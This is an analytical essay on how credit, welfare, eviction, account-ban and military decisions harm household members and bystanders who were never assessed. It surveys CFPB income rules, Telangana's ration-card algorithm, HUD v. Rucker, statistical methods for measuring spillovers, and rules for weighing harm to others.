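The CFPB, which had taken over the rule, then learned that several issuers were refusing people with high credit scores because of the incomes they stated. It suspected that many of them were stay-at-home spouses or partners, but it had only summary data and could not confirm this directly. More than 300 people and organisations commented on its plan to change the rule. One woman with excellent credit wrote that an issuer had refused her after she cut her hours to care for a young child. A trade group said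 the rule was unfair to military families, who rely more heavily on one salary.

In May 2013, the CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z)* removed the independence requirement for applicants aged 21 or older. Issuers could then count income to which an applicant had a "reasonable expectation of access". The CFPB reasoned that Congress probably had not meant the requirement to apply to everyone, because it had written "independent" only into the provision for applicants under 21.

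The CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* illustrates the current rule with an applicant who has no job and relies on somebody else's income. If that person earned an invented $5,000 a month, an issuer could count these amounts:

| What the earner does with the salary | Applicant 21 or older | Applicant under 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits all of it in a joint account | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Transfers $1,500 to the applicant's account | $1,500 | $1,500 |
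| Spends $1,200 directly on the applicant's expenses | $1,200 | $0 |
| Shares none of it, and no law gives the applicant a share | $0 | $0 |

The same household income can therefore count in full or not at all, depending on how a couple arrange their money. The CFPB still doesn't let issuers rely solely on an answer about "household income", because two roommates may share a home but no money. This is sensible, but it can keep credit from someone whose partner controls the finances. Supporters of the 2013 change argued that stay-at-home partners need their own credit in case the earner abuses them, dies or becomes disabled. Yet if an abusive partner already keeps his salary to himself, the issuer can't count it, and the partner who most needs her own card may not get one.

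Two consumer groups opposed the change. They were willing to count money in an account the applicant could use, but otherwise preferred a cosigner to debt that relied on possibly unreliable income. A cosigner knows about the debt and agrees to repay it. A partner whose income is only counted in the application isn't liable, but the payments may still come out of his wages, and he may not know the card exists.

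The 2013 rule also lets issuers ignore shared income and count only independent income, as they had to do from 2011. Two issuers with the same information can therefore reach different decisions about the same stay-at-home partner.

### What the April 2026 amendment changed

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that changed three parts of Regulation B, and it took effect on 21 July. The most important change removed the *effects test*, under which a lender could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without intending to discriminate if a practice had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. The CFPB also added a sentence stating that the act does not provide for the test, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

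According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the amendment also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. It stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can join special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB (2026) listed only three subjects for the amendment, so the household rules about applicants, signatures, credit history and notices stayed in place.

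The loss of the effects test could still matter within couples. An issuer that counts only independent income will turn down many stay-at-home partners, most of whom are women. In 2013 an industry commenter asked the CFPB to assure issuers that this would not be sex discrimination. The ability-to-pay rule permits such a policy, so it was always hard to challenge. But a lender could adopt a similar policy for other kinds of loan, and anyone challenging it under the revised Regulation B now needs to show more than an unequal result.

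The CFPB expects the amendment to reduce lenders' costs, which could lower prices for some borrowers, but it had no data to quantify the savings. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the CFPB also acknowledged that other consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

Fair-housing groups and two companies that help lenders find bias in their models sued in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and the parties have until 12 January 2027 to file their arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

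### What happens to partners and children

Some of the best evidence on refusals comes from experiments in which lenders approved a random selection of people they would normally have turned down. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest. They randomly chose 325 of 787 narrowly rejected applicants to be reconsidered. Six to twelve months later, the chosen applicants were more likely to have kept a job, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry. Refusing a loan, even at that interest rate, apparently harmed other members of the applicant's household.

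In *The Impacts of Microcredit* (2015), Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues used a similar design with about 1,200 marginal applicants in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The loans increased self-employment, but 16- to 19-year-olds in the borrowers' households also worked more in the family business, so approving a loan placed a burden on someone other than the applicant. The researchers found no evidence that total household income rose.

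The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. In *The Miracle of Microfinance?* (2015), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues studied 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, India, half of which they randomly chose for expansion by a lender that made loans to groups of women. After 15 to 18 months, they found no significant effect on women's power in the household or on children's education. Only a minority of households borrowed, so a neighbourhood average could hide changes in borrowers' families. In a larger trial in Mexico, reported in *Microcredit Impacts* (2015), Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman found that women gained slightly more say in household decisions, but that their lives were not transformed.

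Money lent to one partner may end up with the other. *Household Matters* (Bernhardt, Field and colleagues, 2019) re-examined experiments that had given loans or grants to small-business owners in India, Sri Lanka and Ghana. Earlier analyses had found that men's businesses profited from the money and women's did not. The new analysis found that women's money often went into their husbands' businesses, and that household income rose by a similar amount whichever partner received it. A lender who looked only at the woman's business would have concluded that her loan had failed.

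These experiments concern mostly poor households and small, expensive loans. We can't infer from them how much a partner or child loses when an American bank refuses someone a credit card, and a family with savings may barely notice. A household's total spending can also rise while one member gains nothing, which researchers will miss unless they measure each person's spending separately.

### One wrong match, one family's food

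Welfare offices often judge a whole household from records about individuals. In the Indian state of Telangana, a ration card entitles a family to subsidised grain. The state uses software called Samagra Vedika to link records across government databases and find families that should not qualify, for example because they own a car.

*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, Al Jazeera, 2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The software confused her late husband, Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and the whole family lost its subsidy. The software misclassified one man, and the resulting decision also affected the other members of his household, whom it had not classified.

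Larger families are more exposed to such mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly links 1% of people to a car, and one link is enough to cancel a card. If the errors are independent, a person living alone has a 1% chance of losing the card, while a family of ten has about a 9.6% chance. The cancellation also takes food from ten people instead of one. An error rate per person would therefore understate the problem.

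The journalists reported that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, though the software may not have been responsible for all of them. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled cards. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 applicants eligible, or about 7.5%. That percentage covers only people who asked for a recheck and whose requests had been processed, so it isn't the software's error rate. Some wrongly excluded families may never have asked.

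A correct match can also produce a bad decision. If a grown-up son buys a car and shares none of his earnings, the record is accurate but his parents are no richer. Someone would have to visit or call the family to find this out. The state could leave the card active until then, though some families that don't qualify would keep getting grain. A right of appeal is a weaker protection here because the family would go without the grain while it waits.

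### Evicted for what someone else did

In *HUD v. Rucker* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered whether public housing authorities could evict tenants for other people's drug crimes that the tenants hadn't known about. Federal law requires public housing leases to allow eviction for drug-related crime by a tenant, a household member or a guest. The Oakland Housing Authority in California had moved to evict four elderly tenants. It alleged that Pearlie Rucker's daughter had been carrying cocaine three blocks from home, and that the grandsons of two other tenants had smoked marijuana in the car park. The fourth tenant was a disabled man of 75 whose carer allegedly had cocaine in his flat.

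The Court ruled for the authority without dissent, finding that Congress had clearly allowed such evictions whether or not the tenant knew, or should have known, about the drugs. It reasoned that tenants who risk losing their homes will watch their households more closely, and that a tenant who can't control drug crime by household members is a threat to other residents. Those neighbours are also bystanders, and an eviction may make them safer.

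Whether or not collective punishment can be fair, both reasons depend on the facts of each case. The threat of eviction can't make a tenant prevent something she can't discover. If the danger comes from one person, removing that person may be enough. The authority dropped its case against Rucker after her daughter went to prison and no longer threatened the neighbours.

The Court stressed that the law permits these evictions but doesn't require them. Local authorities can consider how serious the offence was, how bad crime is in the area and what the tenant did to prevent it. Federal housing regulations also let them consider the effect on family members who weren't involved, and let the family stay on the condition that the offender leaves. This is narrower than evicting the whole household, but it can force a grandmother to choose between keeping her home and housing a teenage grandson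 who has nowhere else to go.

### Should the system judge the whole household?

When a decision affects a household, the system can classify the household rather than one member. This works well for judging shared need. An official can't tell how much food help a mother needs from her wages alone, because that depends on how many people she feeds and what others in the home earn. Assessing the household can also correct a refusal that looks sensible when only one person is considered, such as refusing credit to a stay-at-home partner who has no salary but pays the bills from a joint account.

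Classifying a household as a unit doesn't by itself show what each person in it has. Suppose a couple have $4,000 a month and one partner controls $3,600 of it. A household assessment would find an average of $2,000 each, and the poorer partner could lose a benefit she needs. Assessing her alone would show that she controls only $400. But to do that, the official would need to know how the couple divide their money, which they may not want to reveal and may not agree about.

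Judging people together works worst when the decision depends on their conduct. A woman who has always paid her debts could lose a loan because her husband has not paid his. She would have a reason to hide the relationship or leave it, and leaving is harder without credit of her own. If a lender keeps one shared score after a couple separates, each partner can still be penalized for the other's mistakes.

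Judging every household as a unit would also intrude on privacy, because the lender would need to know who lives with each applicant, what those people earn and what they owe. A brother who moved in for a month might have to disclose his debts so that his sister could get a phone contract. The restrictions on asking about a spouse prevent much of this, but they also leave the lender ignorant about people its decision may affect.

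It is often better to choose the unit, individual or household, separately for each part of the decision. A welfare office could assess need by household but require evidence about each individual before it accuses anyone of fraud. If someone did commit fraud, the office could recover the money from that person without stopping the children's food aid. This would be harder to administer, and some families would benefit from fraud they knew about. A lender could still judge applicants individually but offer a smaller loan or a longer repayment period when a refusal would cause hardship at home.

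Another option is a joint application, where the lender judges two people together only if both apply. They decide whether to combine their incomes and debts, and both become liable. This respects their independence better than an automatic household score, provided that neither is under pressure. A controlling partner can insist on a joint loan, and the signatures won't show the lender that the other person was pressured.

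## How can effects on people who were never classified be measured?

A lender that wants to know how its refusals affect applicants' partners and children has two problems. It has no data on them because they never applied. Even if it collected some, it would still have to estimate how they would have fared if the applicant had received the loan. Statisticians have good methods for the second problem, but most assume that an action affects only its target.

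### What an ordinary comparison assumes

In an ordinary trial, researchers give a treatment to some units, such as patients, fields or accounts, withhold it from others and compare their average outcomes. Each unit has two *potential outcomes*, one with the treatment and one without, but researchers see only one of them. If they choose the treated units at random, the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment.

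This works only if each unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and nobody else's. If **W** is the full list of treatments and *W*ᵢ is the treatment of unit *i*, the assumption is

*Y*ᵢ(**W**) = *Y*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ).

Interference occurs when treating one person or plot affects the outcome for another. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, note that interference was rare in most medical trials and in farm experiments, where researchers could leave space between plots, but that it is often the norm in social settings.

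Their example is a rental website that adds videos to some of its properties. Customers may switch to those properties from the others without booking any more often. Suppose each group had 100 bookings before the change, and afterwards the properties with videos have 110 and the others have 90. The comparison shows a gain of 20 bookings, but adding videos to every property might produce no gain.

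A company that bans accounts can make the same mistake, because people who lose one account may move to another that the company is using for comparison. It can also make the simpler mistake of following only the accounts it judged. It may then see spam fall but have no record of the family that shared one of those accounts.

### Power plants and hospital admissions

Zigler and Papadogeorgou (2018), in *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference*, developed a framework for measuring how an action on one kind of unit affects another kind. "Bipartite" means that there are two kinds of unit, with links between them. The *intervention units* are the ones acted on, which in their study were 473 American power plants, some of which had installed equipment to cut nitrogen oxide emissions. The effects are measured on the *outcome units*. These were 23,458 zip codes, for which the researchers had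 data on hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease among people on Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for those over 65.

The equipment is installed at power plants, but hospital admissions are counted by zip code, and wind can carry pollution from many plants to the same zip code. So the researchers let *A*ᵢ be 1 if plant *i* has the equipment and 0 if it doesn't, and listed these values as **A** = (*A*₁, …, *A*₄₇₃). The potential outcome *Y*ⱼ(**A**) is the number of admissions zip code *j* would have if the equipment were installed at exactly the plants marked 1 in **A**.

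There are 2⁴⁷³ possible lists, too many to study. Zigler and Papadogeorgou reduce the number with an *interference mapping*, a table with a row for each zip code and a column for each plant. An entry is 1 if the plant can affect the zip code and 0 otherwise, so a zip code's outcome depends only on the plants marked 1 in its row. For bans, the rows would be people and the columns accounts. A person's row would show every account they depend on, and an account's column would show everyone whom closing it could affect, which is the human part of its footprint.

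The framework separates two effects. Let α be the probability that each of the other relevant plants has the equipment, and let *Ȳ*ⱼ be the average outcome over the lists which that probability produces. The *direct effect* of plant *i* on zip code *j* is

*Ȳ*ⱼ(*A*ᵢ = 1; α) − *Ȳ*ⱼ(*A*ᵢ = 0; α),

which compares having the equipment at plant *i* with not having it while α stays the same. The *indirect effect* keeps plant *i* as it is and changes the others:

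*Ȳ*ⱼ(*A*ᵢ = *a*; α) − *Ȳ*ⱼ(*A*ᵢ = *a*; α′).

"Direct" is slightly odd here because nobody treats a zip code directly. Researchers have to choose which plant counts as the main one for each zip code, and Zigler and Papadogeorgou chose the nearest.

The plants that got the equipment weren't chosen at random, so the researchers used data on the plants, the weather and the local population to estimate how likely each observed pattern of installations was, and gave more weight to the unlikely ones. This corrects for differences between places only if the data include every important influence on both the installations and the admissions.

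They found that equipment at the nearest plant reduced admissions, though by less when more of the other plants also had it. Where the nearest plant had no equipment, raising the other plants' probability of having it from 10% to 45.8% would reduce admissions by about 56 per zip code (95% confidence interval 26 to 87). An analyst who linked each zip code only to its nearest plant would have missed this benefit.

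The estimate is approximate because the researchers made the calculation manageable by sorting the plants into 50 regional clusters and assuming that no pollution crossed between them, which they call a "nontrivial simplification". They also averaged over zip codes, whereas someone deciding whether to close an account needs to know how closing it would affect everyone linked to it. They describe an effect of this kind, the effect of one plant averaged over all the places downwind, but leave it for future work. It is harder to define because each of those places has its own set of other plants affecting it.

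### Two accounts and three people

Even with a map of the links, *Y*ⱼ(**A**) can take a different value for every combination of treatments. *Bipartite Interference and Air Pollution Transport* (2020), a follow-up to the power plant study, points out that without further assumptions there is no clear definition of what it means to treat an outcome unit. An *exposure mapping* supplies one by summarising how much of the treatment reaches each unit. Researchers commonly cite Aronow and Samii for the idea. A simple version, which Tan, Bayati and colleagues (2025) use in *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility*, is a weighted sum:

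*E*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢ.

For bans, *A*ᵢ is 1 if the company bans account *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ can be the share of person *j*'s use that goes through that account.

Suppose Ana holds account 1 and Cara holds account 2. Ben holds neither but uses both equally for his work, so he is a bystander whichever account the company judges. He has a weight of 0.5 on each account, and Ana and Cara each have a weight of 1 on their own. If one account closes, Ben moves his work to the other and loses an hour, but if both close, he loses ten hours.

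| Accounts banned | Exposure of Ana, Ben, Cara | Hours lost by Ana, Ben, Cara | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Account 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 5 |
| Account 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 5 |
| Both | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 10, 4 | 18 |

Account 1 is Ben's main account. The direct effect of banning it is 1 hour if account 2 stays open, but 9 hours if account 2 is already banned. With account 1 banned, the indirect effect of also banning account 2 is 9 hours. The *total effect*, which compares banning both accounts with banning neither, is 10 hours, the sum of a direct effect of 1 hour and an indirect effect of 9 hours.

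If the company bans account 2 with probability α, the average direct effect of banning account 1 is 1 + 8α hours, or 1.8 hours when α is 10% and 5 hours when it is 50%. Each ban does Ben more harm as other accounts are banned, because he has fewer alternatives, whereas each installation at the power plants did less good as others were added. A company that measured the harm of bans while it was banning few accounts could therefore badly underestimate the harm of banning many.

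A study that followed only the two account holders would count 8 of the 18 hours lost when both accounts close. A study that measured each ban separately and added the results would count 10. Whether either ban is worth the hours lost is a separate policy question.

*Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) explains that the definitions depend on a correct exposure mapping. Under a correct mapping, two sets of bans that give a person the same exposure must have the same effect on that person. Ben's exposure is 0.5 whichever single account closes. If his only copy of his tax records were in account 2, losing that account would be much worse, but his exposure would still be 0.5. The paper proposes learning the mapping from data and then testing it, instead of relying on the analyst's guess.

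### Experiments that can detect spillovers

A company can randomise what it does in borderline cases, for instance by suspending some accounts and sending others a warning, even though it would have no good reason to ban people at random more generally. The South African lender did much the same when it reconsidered a random selection of narrowly rejected applicants.

In *two-stage randomisation*, researchers assign whole groups to different intensities of treatment, then randomly choose which members of each group to treat. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial of this kind in Honduras. The researchers randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the proportion of households to treat, and then randomly picked the households. They could measure the direct effect by comparing treated and untreated households in the same village. They could measure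 the spillover effect by comparing untreated households in treated villages with households in control villages, and the total effect by comparing treated households with households in control villages.

Suppose a company did this with groups of connected accounts, and people lost the following hours on average:

- 10 hours if the company suspended their own account
- 3 hours if it suspended only other accounts in their group
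- none in groups where it suspended nobody

The direct effect would be 7 hours, the spillover 3 and the total 10. An ordinary trial within one group would measure only the 7 hours, because its baseline would already include the 3 hours that everybody else lost.

This design relies on *partial interference*, the assumption that groups don't affect one another. Villages come close to meeting it, but people who share accounts often don't. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that two-stage randomisation may not be feasible when each person's set of influential contacts overlaps with other people's. Ben illustrates this problem, because he would belong to both groups if accounts 1 and 2 were in different ones. Two-stage trials are also rare, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*.

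Randomising clusters is simpler. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials in which researchers assign whole communities, instead of individuals, to treatment groups. A company could put accounts with many shared users into the same cluster and apply one policy to all of them. It could then compare clusters to estimate the policy's effect on everyone in them, including people whom no classifier scored. If Ana, Ben and Cara formed one cluster, the company would compare 0 hours with 18. It would not learn that a single ban causes a loss of only 5 hours, because it would never ban just one of them.

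A trial needs many clusters with few links between them. A trial with a million people in ten clusters has only ten units to randomise, so chance differences between the clusters can hide a large effect. This is a particular problem for actions such as blocking internet addresses, where a few very crowded addresses account for much of the harm and a trial might not include any of them.

Sometimes the company can randomise only part of the system. Tan and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing app that displays economy cars more prominently. Premium cars aren't eligible for this treatment, but they may still gain or lose passengers. The researchers define two effects of treating every eligible unit rather than none. The *primary total treatment effect* is the change in outcomes that comes through the eligible units, and the *secondary total treatment effect* is the change that comes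 through the ineligible ones. In a trial of bans on personal accounts, the secondary effect would include what happens when people who lose those accounts move their files to an employer's account.

To estimate the primary effect, the researchers randomise among the eligible units, calculate everyone's exposure and use machine learning to model how outcomes vary with it. They then predict outcomes at full exposure and at none. In their simulations, where they knew the true effect, a basic comparison that ignored interference underestimated it by 15–20%. The secondary effects were about 17% as large as the primary ones, and an analyst who assumed no spillovers would have set them to zero.

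The researchers also reanalysed two real experiments, with about 7,000 and 8,000 eligible units. In one, the reanalysis changed the main measure for the decision from a statistically insignificant fall to a significant rise. Nobody knows the true effect in that experiment, so this shows that the method can change a decision, but not that it made the decision better. The researchers' only check was whether another measure moved in the direction they expected from economic theory, and it did in both experiments.

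A platform may also enrol only a random sample of units in a trial to limit its risk. *EARL* (Kurennoy, 2026) shows that ignoring the rest shrinks a standard estimate in proportion to the share enrolled. Suppose everyone uses ten accounts and loses an hour for each one banned. Banning all the accounts would make each person lose 10 hours, but if only a tenth of accounts were in the trial, the standard estimate would be about 1 hour.

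Kurennoy's correction keeps the full map of links. It gives more weight to people with more accounts in the trial, and divides the weight of each of those links by its chance of being included. The result is right on average if the total effect on a person is the sum of the accounts' separate effects. This isn't true for Ben, so estimating the effect on him would need a different model. The correction can also be noisy when few units take part, and Kurennoy found that the uncorrected estimate then sometimes has a smaller overall error.

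### When the map is wrong

All of these methods except cluster trials rely heavily on knowing who is linked to what, and complete records are rare. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* notes that mapping a whole network is often expensive and difficult. Researchers therefore often recruit a sample of people and ask them to bring in some of their contacts, which leaves other links unrecorded. They can then check how much their result would change if a given number of links were missing. The missing links matter less if only an implausibly large number of them would overturn the conclusion.

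Another approach is to model the uncertainty in the links, as *Causal health impacts of power plant emission controls* (2023) does for the paths that pollution takes. Shirani and Bayati (2024), in *Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference*, estimate a total effect without knowing the network. A company could use their method to learn whether its bans do more harm than it thought, but it would still need to know at least part of the network to find out who is harmed and which bans to narrow.

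Links can also change during the study. Tan and colleagues assume that the treatment doesn't alter them, but a ban cuts the link between a person and an account, and people then form new ones. If an analyst maps the links a month after the bans, users of the banned accounts will appear to have had no link to them, so the map has to show the links as they were before the bans. Even that map will leave out people who would have joined an account later.

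Some people never enter the data. The power plant study could not count a heart attack in a 40-year-old without Medicare. *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) uses a conflict database that draws on media reports and includes an event only if at least one person died. It lists 18,421 events in Afghanistan between 2013 and 2020 with a known district and week. It would omit a strike that destroyed ten homes without killing anyone, or a death that no journalist reported. Company records have a similar gap, because someone who loses access stops generating activity. An analyst who averages only over people who are still active leaves out those who gave up the service, which makes the ban look less harmful.

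Effects can also reach beyond the mapped area. Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects*, criticise earlier research on air strikes for choosing fixed distances. Studies of Vietnam looked within 2 km or 5 km of a bombed hamlet, and one of Pakistan used steps of 25 km. A circle that is too small leaves out affected people, and it biases the comparison if researchers use places just outside it as controls. Suppose a strike lowers school attendance by 10 percentage points inside the circle and by 4 just outside. The estimated effect would be a drop of 6 points, and the analyst would count the children outside as unharmed.

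These effects can occur without any physical damage. *Applying Computational Engineering Modelling to Analyse the Social Impact of Conflict* (2025) cites research in Afghanistan that found schooling suffered even in districts with no clashes, because of parents' fear and rumours. Measuring effects within a wider circle would capture some of this, but rumours don't spread evenly in all directions.

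### Air strikes and other actions nobody can randomise

Researchers cannot choose bombing targets at random, and simply comparing bombed places with others is misleading. Most American air strikes in Iraq in 2007 and 2008 supported troops already under attack. Violence would therefore have been higher near the strikes even if the strikes had no effect on it.

Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data*, studied 2,246 of these strikes and 68,573 insurgent attacks. They asked how many attacks would follow if commanders used a different strategy, such as averaging six strikes a day instead of one, with the same geographical spread. They did not try to isolate the effect of each strike. They used data on recent attacks, earlier strikes, aid spending, roads and settlements to estimate how likely each day's actual pattern of strikes was. They then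 gave more weight to days whose pattern was more likely under the hypothetical strategy than under the real one.

Their method allows for effects at any distance from a strike. More strikes over a week or a month appeared to lead to more insurgent attacks, and concentrating strikes on Baghdad for a month appeared to shift attacks towards Mosul. Some of the displaced attacks were up to 400 km away. People living there would be outside any circle a planner drew around a target in Baghdad.

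The researchers acknowledge that commanders may have acted on information that isn't in the data, and that the findings were somewhat sensitive to such hidden factors. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) points out that the method also needs many time periods and a correct model of where strikes fall. It can compare strategies over 17 months, but it can't estimate what a single strike did to the surrounding streets.

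The outcome in that study was insurgent violence, which is only part of what civilians suffer. Mukaigawara and colleagues came closer to measuring civilian harm. They found each strike's target on old satellite images, drew an estimated blast radius around it and recorded what was inside. They counted strikes on residential compounds or settlements as civilian, but not strikes on roads or empty land. This shows what kind of place a bomb hit, but not whether anyone was there.

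They again found that attacks rose, with the increase becoming statistically significant after seven to ten days of heavier bombing. They found little evidence that harm to civilians explained the rise. That finding concerns what motivated the insurgents and is not evidence that the strikes did civilians little harm. The delay in the increase shows that a count taken the day after a strike can miss effects that appear a week later.

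### What thresholds and surveys can recover

The effects of a classifier with a fixed cut-off are easier to study in one way than those of an air strike. If a company closes every account that scores above 0.85, it closes an account at 0.851 but not one at 0.849, though the two are probably very similar. Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off is called a *regression discontinuity design*, which Cinelli and colleagues describe as widely used in the social and biomedical sciences. Here, researchers would compare the other users of accounts on either side of the cut-off, who may never have had a score themselves.

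This comparison works only if the company applied the cut-off consistently and the researchers know who used the accounts on both sides of it. People like Ben, who may use one account on each side, make the two groups harder to compare. The result applies only near the cut-off, since accounts with higher scores may have much larger or smaller footprints.

A follow-up survey can then record what the company's logs don't, such as lost income or a missed medical appointment. The survey works best if the researchers list the users before the decision and later ask both groups the same questions. Asking only people whose account closed would show how they are doing, but not how they would have done if it had stayed open. Waiting for complaints is worse still, because it selects people who knew what had happened and whom to contact.

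Some people won't answer, and they may be the ones who lost most. Suppose the researchers contact 100 bystanders, 60 reply and 15 of those report a serious loss. The true number is between 15 and 55, depending on how many of the other 40 had one. The researchers can narrow this range by picking 20 of those 40 at random and making a much greater effort to reach them. If they reach all 20 and 10 report a serious loss, the best estimate is that 20 of the 40 had one, which makes 35 in all.

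Surveys are much harder after a strike, because survivors move away and the area may be too dangerous to visit. Investigators can still count deaths in the field, and phone records can show where people went, though a family that shares one phone appears in the records as one person.

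## Should harm to others be a cost, a limit or a prohibition?

People who agree on every fact, including the exact harm to bystanders, can still reach different decisions because they use different rules. The threshold formula subtracts that harm from the benefit. An operator could instead set a limit on the harm, protect whoever would lose most, or prohibit certain actions regardless of their benefit.

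### One suspect and three possible responses

Suppose a bank suspects a customer of running a scam. It could pause every account at his branch for an hour, which would also freeze money he has passed to accomplices who bank there. It could close the joint account he shares with his wife, whose wages go into it. Or it could hold his large payments until the recipients confirm them in person, in which case three innocent recipients would each lose a morning. The values below are invented, and the benefits already allow for the chance that the bank is wrong about him.

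| Response | Benefit | Bystanders | Harm to each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the branch | 100 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Close the joint account | 60 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Check large payments | 30 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Under a cap or a condition, the bank takes the permitted response with the largest benefit.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus harm | Pause | 50, against 45 and 24 |
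| Benefit minus twice the harm | Close | 30, against 0 and 18 |
| Benefit minus four times the harm | Check | 6, against −100 and 0 |
| Harm of at most 20 per action | Close | The pause exceeds the cap |
| Harm of at most 30 over five such cases | Check, five times | Benefit of 150, against 120 for two closures |
| Smallest loss for the worst-hit person | Pause | 0.1, against 15 and 2 |
| No bystander may lose access to their own money | Check | Both other responses break the condition |

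Under the worst-hit rule, the bank must also count the scam's victims, because otherwise doing nothing would always rank best. The table is based on three assumptions: one victim would lose 20 if the bank did nothing, any of the three responses would prevent that loss, and no remaining victim would lose more than 0.1.

### Where each rule fails

A sum lets a large benefit outweigh any number of small harms, and treats the wife's loss of 15 as equal to 150 customers waiting an hour. It also requires choosing a weight for harm, which changes the best action. In this example, the bank should pause the branch if the weight is below about 1.1, close the account if it is between 1.1 and 3.3, use the check if it is between 3.3 and 5, and do nothing if it is higher. Kulynych and colleagues note that economists commonly treat social benefit as the sum of individual utilities, but they argue that a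 function can't capture everything about human needs or the differences in power between a provider and the people it affects.

A cap per action permits harm of 19 as readily as harm of 1. If the bank closed a joint account in each of five cases, it would cause harm of 75 in total without exceeding its cap of 20. It could also keep the branch pause under the cap by dividing the customers into three groups and pausing each in turn, for harm of about 17 each time. People may also see the cap as an allowance and stop looking for a less harmful option once they are below it. The limits that Israeli officers described in Gaza seem to have worked this way, and the American casualty cut-off may have too.

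A cap on total harm limits how far small harms can add up, but somebody has to decide which period and which decisions it covers. If the bank closes joint accounts in its first two cases, it has used up its cap of 30 and can't respond to the next three, however serious they are. The cap also doesn't limit what any one person suffers, so all 30 could fall on one family.

Protecting the worst-hit person avoids that, but it ignores how many people are harmed. The bank would still choose the pause if it affected five million customers instead of 500, because each would lose only 0.1. A milder version gives extra weight to losses to people who are already badly off. If the wife has no savings, a week without her wages would then count for more than the same sum lost by a rich customer. This is again a weighted sum, and people can disagree about its weights too.

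A condition holds whatever the benefit, which can make it too rigid. If the scammer were about to empty the 500 customers' accounts, they might all welcome an hour's pause, but the condition in the table would still forbid it. The bank could make an exception for people who agree, though it would have to reach all 500 in time. A stricter condition, that no bystander may suffer any harm, would rule out all three responses and leave the victim to lose 20. Kulynych and colleagues similarly argue that designers at well-meaning providers tend to assume some solution meets a minimum standard for everybody, when there may not be one.

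### How the laws of war combine the rules

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, combines several of these forms. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, though both accept that customary law binds them to a rule of proportionality.

Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of an attack, whatever the military benefit. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Even then, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent later that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend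 the attack. They must also warn civilians in advance unless circumstances don't permit it.

A numerical limit can't replace the duty to minimise harm. Suppose the limit is 15 civilian deaths and a planned strike would probably kill 12. If an available smaller bomb would achieve the same result and kill three, using the larger one breaks Article 57, even though the strike is within the limit. Nobody has to weigh lives against military gain to make this comparison, because the gain is the same either way.

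Proportionality does require commanders to judge how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law observes that the law gives no objective standard for this. Chatham House (2018), the British foreign policy institute, says that planners must assign a weight to each side, and calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard". It recommends that armed forces develop methods to help commanders assign the weights. The rule therefore has some of the difficulties of a weighted sum, but it doesn't oblige commanders to attack when the advantage outweighs the harm, and their other duties still apply.

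Lawyers also have to decide whether to judge one strike or a whole operation, which resembles the choice between a cap on each action and a cap on the total. According to the *Joint Symposium* on the Chatham House report, published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, an attack should be judged alone if its advantage doesn't depend on other acts. If other parts of a larger operation contribute to that advantage, the assessment should cover the whole operation. Either way, the assessment must count harm and advantage over the same acts, so that a commander can't weigh the gains of a month's campaign against the deaths from one afternoon.

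Planners who judge an operation only as a whole can miss a pointless strike. Suppose ten strikes together bring an advantage of 100 and harm of 40, but the tenth adds harm of 10 and no advantage. The operation might pass, although leaving out the tenth strike would achieve just as much with a quarter less harm. Planners applying the duty to minimise harm would notice this if they also looked at what each strike adds.

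They must also decide how far from the explosion to count harm. The Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025) says that for many years the rule was understood to cover damage within some radius of the impact. On that reading, patients who die because a distant power station has failed are left out of the comparison, and changing the weights can't correct that.

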